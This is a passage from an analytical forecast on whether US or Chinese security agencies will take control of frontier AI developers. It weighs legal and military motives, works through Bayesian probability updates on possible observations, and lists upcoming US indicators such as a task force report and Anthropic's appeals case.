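The motive for a takeover may also be stronger in the United States. It has more capable models, and its armed forces already use them in combat. According to Asia Times, the American military used a system that included Claude to help identify and strike 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. The Cairo Review essay lists such dependence as one of four possible triggers for tighter control, because a military that relies on a model will want to be sure nobody can withhold it. The Chinese army can download many of the models it uses, so it has less reason to fear that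 a developer will cut it off.

China is therefore an easier case than the United States in law but a harder one in motive, and these differences have opposite effects on the comparison. Nobody has measured either difference well enough to know which is larger. That is a reason to give the Chinese evidence only a little weight when judging the United States.

### Which observations would be most informative?

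We would learn far more from an open takeover in China than we have from the lack of one. In the worked example, the chance that a security agency would visibly take command of a leading Chinese developer was 40 per cent if the hypothesis is true and 5 per cent if it is false. Seeing that happen would have raised the probability of the hypothesis from 36 to about 82 per cent, more than any number of new permits would.

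The best evidence against the hypothesis would be a Chinese developer that overtook the American ones and stayed under the supervision of economic ministries. That outcome could not be explained by Chinese models not yet being powerful enough. If it were 20 per cent likely if the hypothesis is true and 80 per cent likely if it is false, observing it would lower the hypothesis's probability from 26 to about 8 per cent. A third country with a strong developer would also be a useful test, particularly if its government was reacting less to Washington or Beijing.

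For a forecast about the United States, though, American events are more direct evidence. The task force's report is due around the beginning of February 2027. A recommendation that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency get compulsory powers over developers would matter a great deal, while a proposal to give those powers to the Commerce Department would point to steering instead. The full appeals court's decision on Anthropic's case will help show how far judges will let the military punish a company that refuses its terms.

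A second refusal by a developer would be the most informative event in the United States. If the government used the Defense Production Act to force a developer to supply a model for a use it had rejected, and the courts allowed it, a security body would have had the final say over at least that use. A security body would also have the final say over a release if the NSA's director could hold back a model that its developer wanted to release. As far as the public record shows, neither had happened by the end of November 2026.
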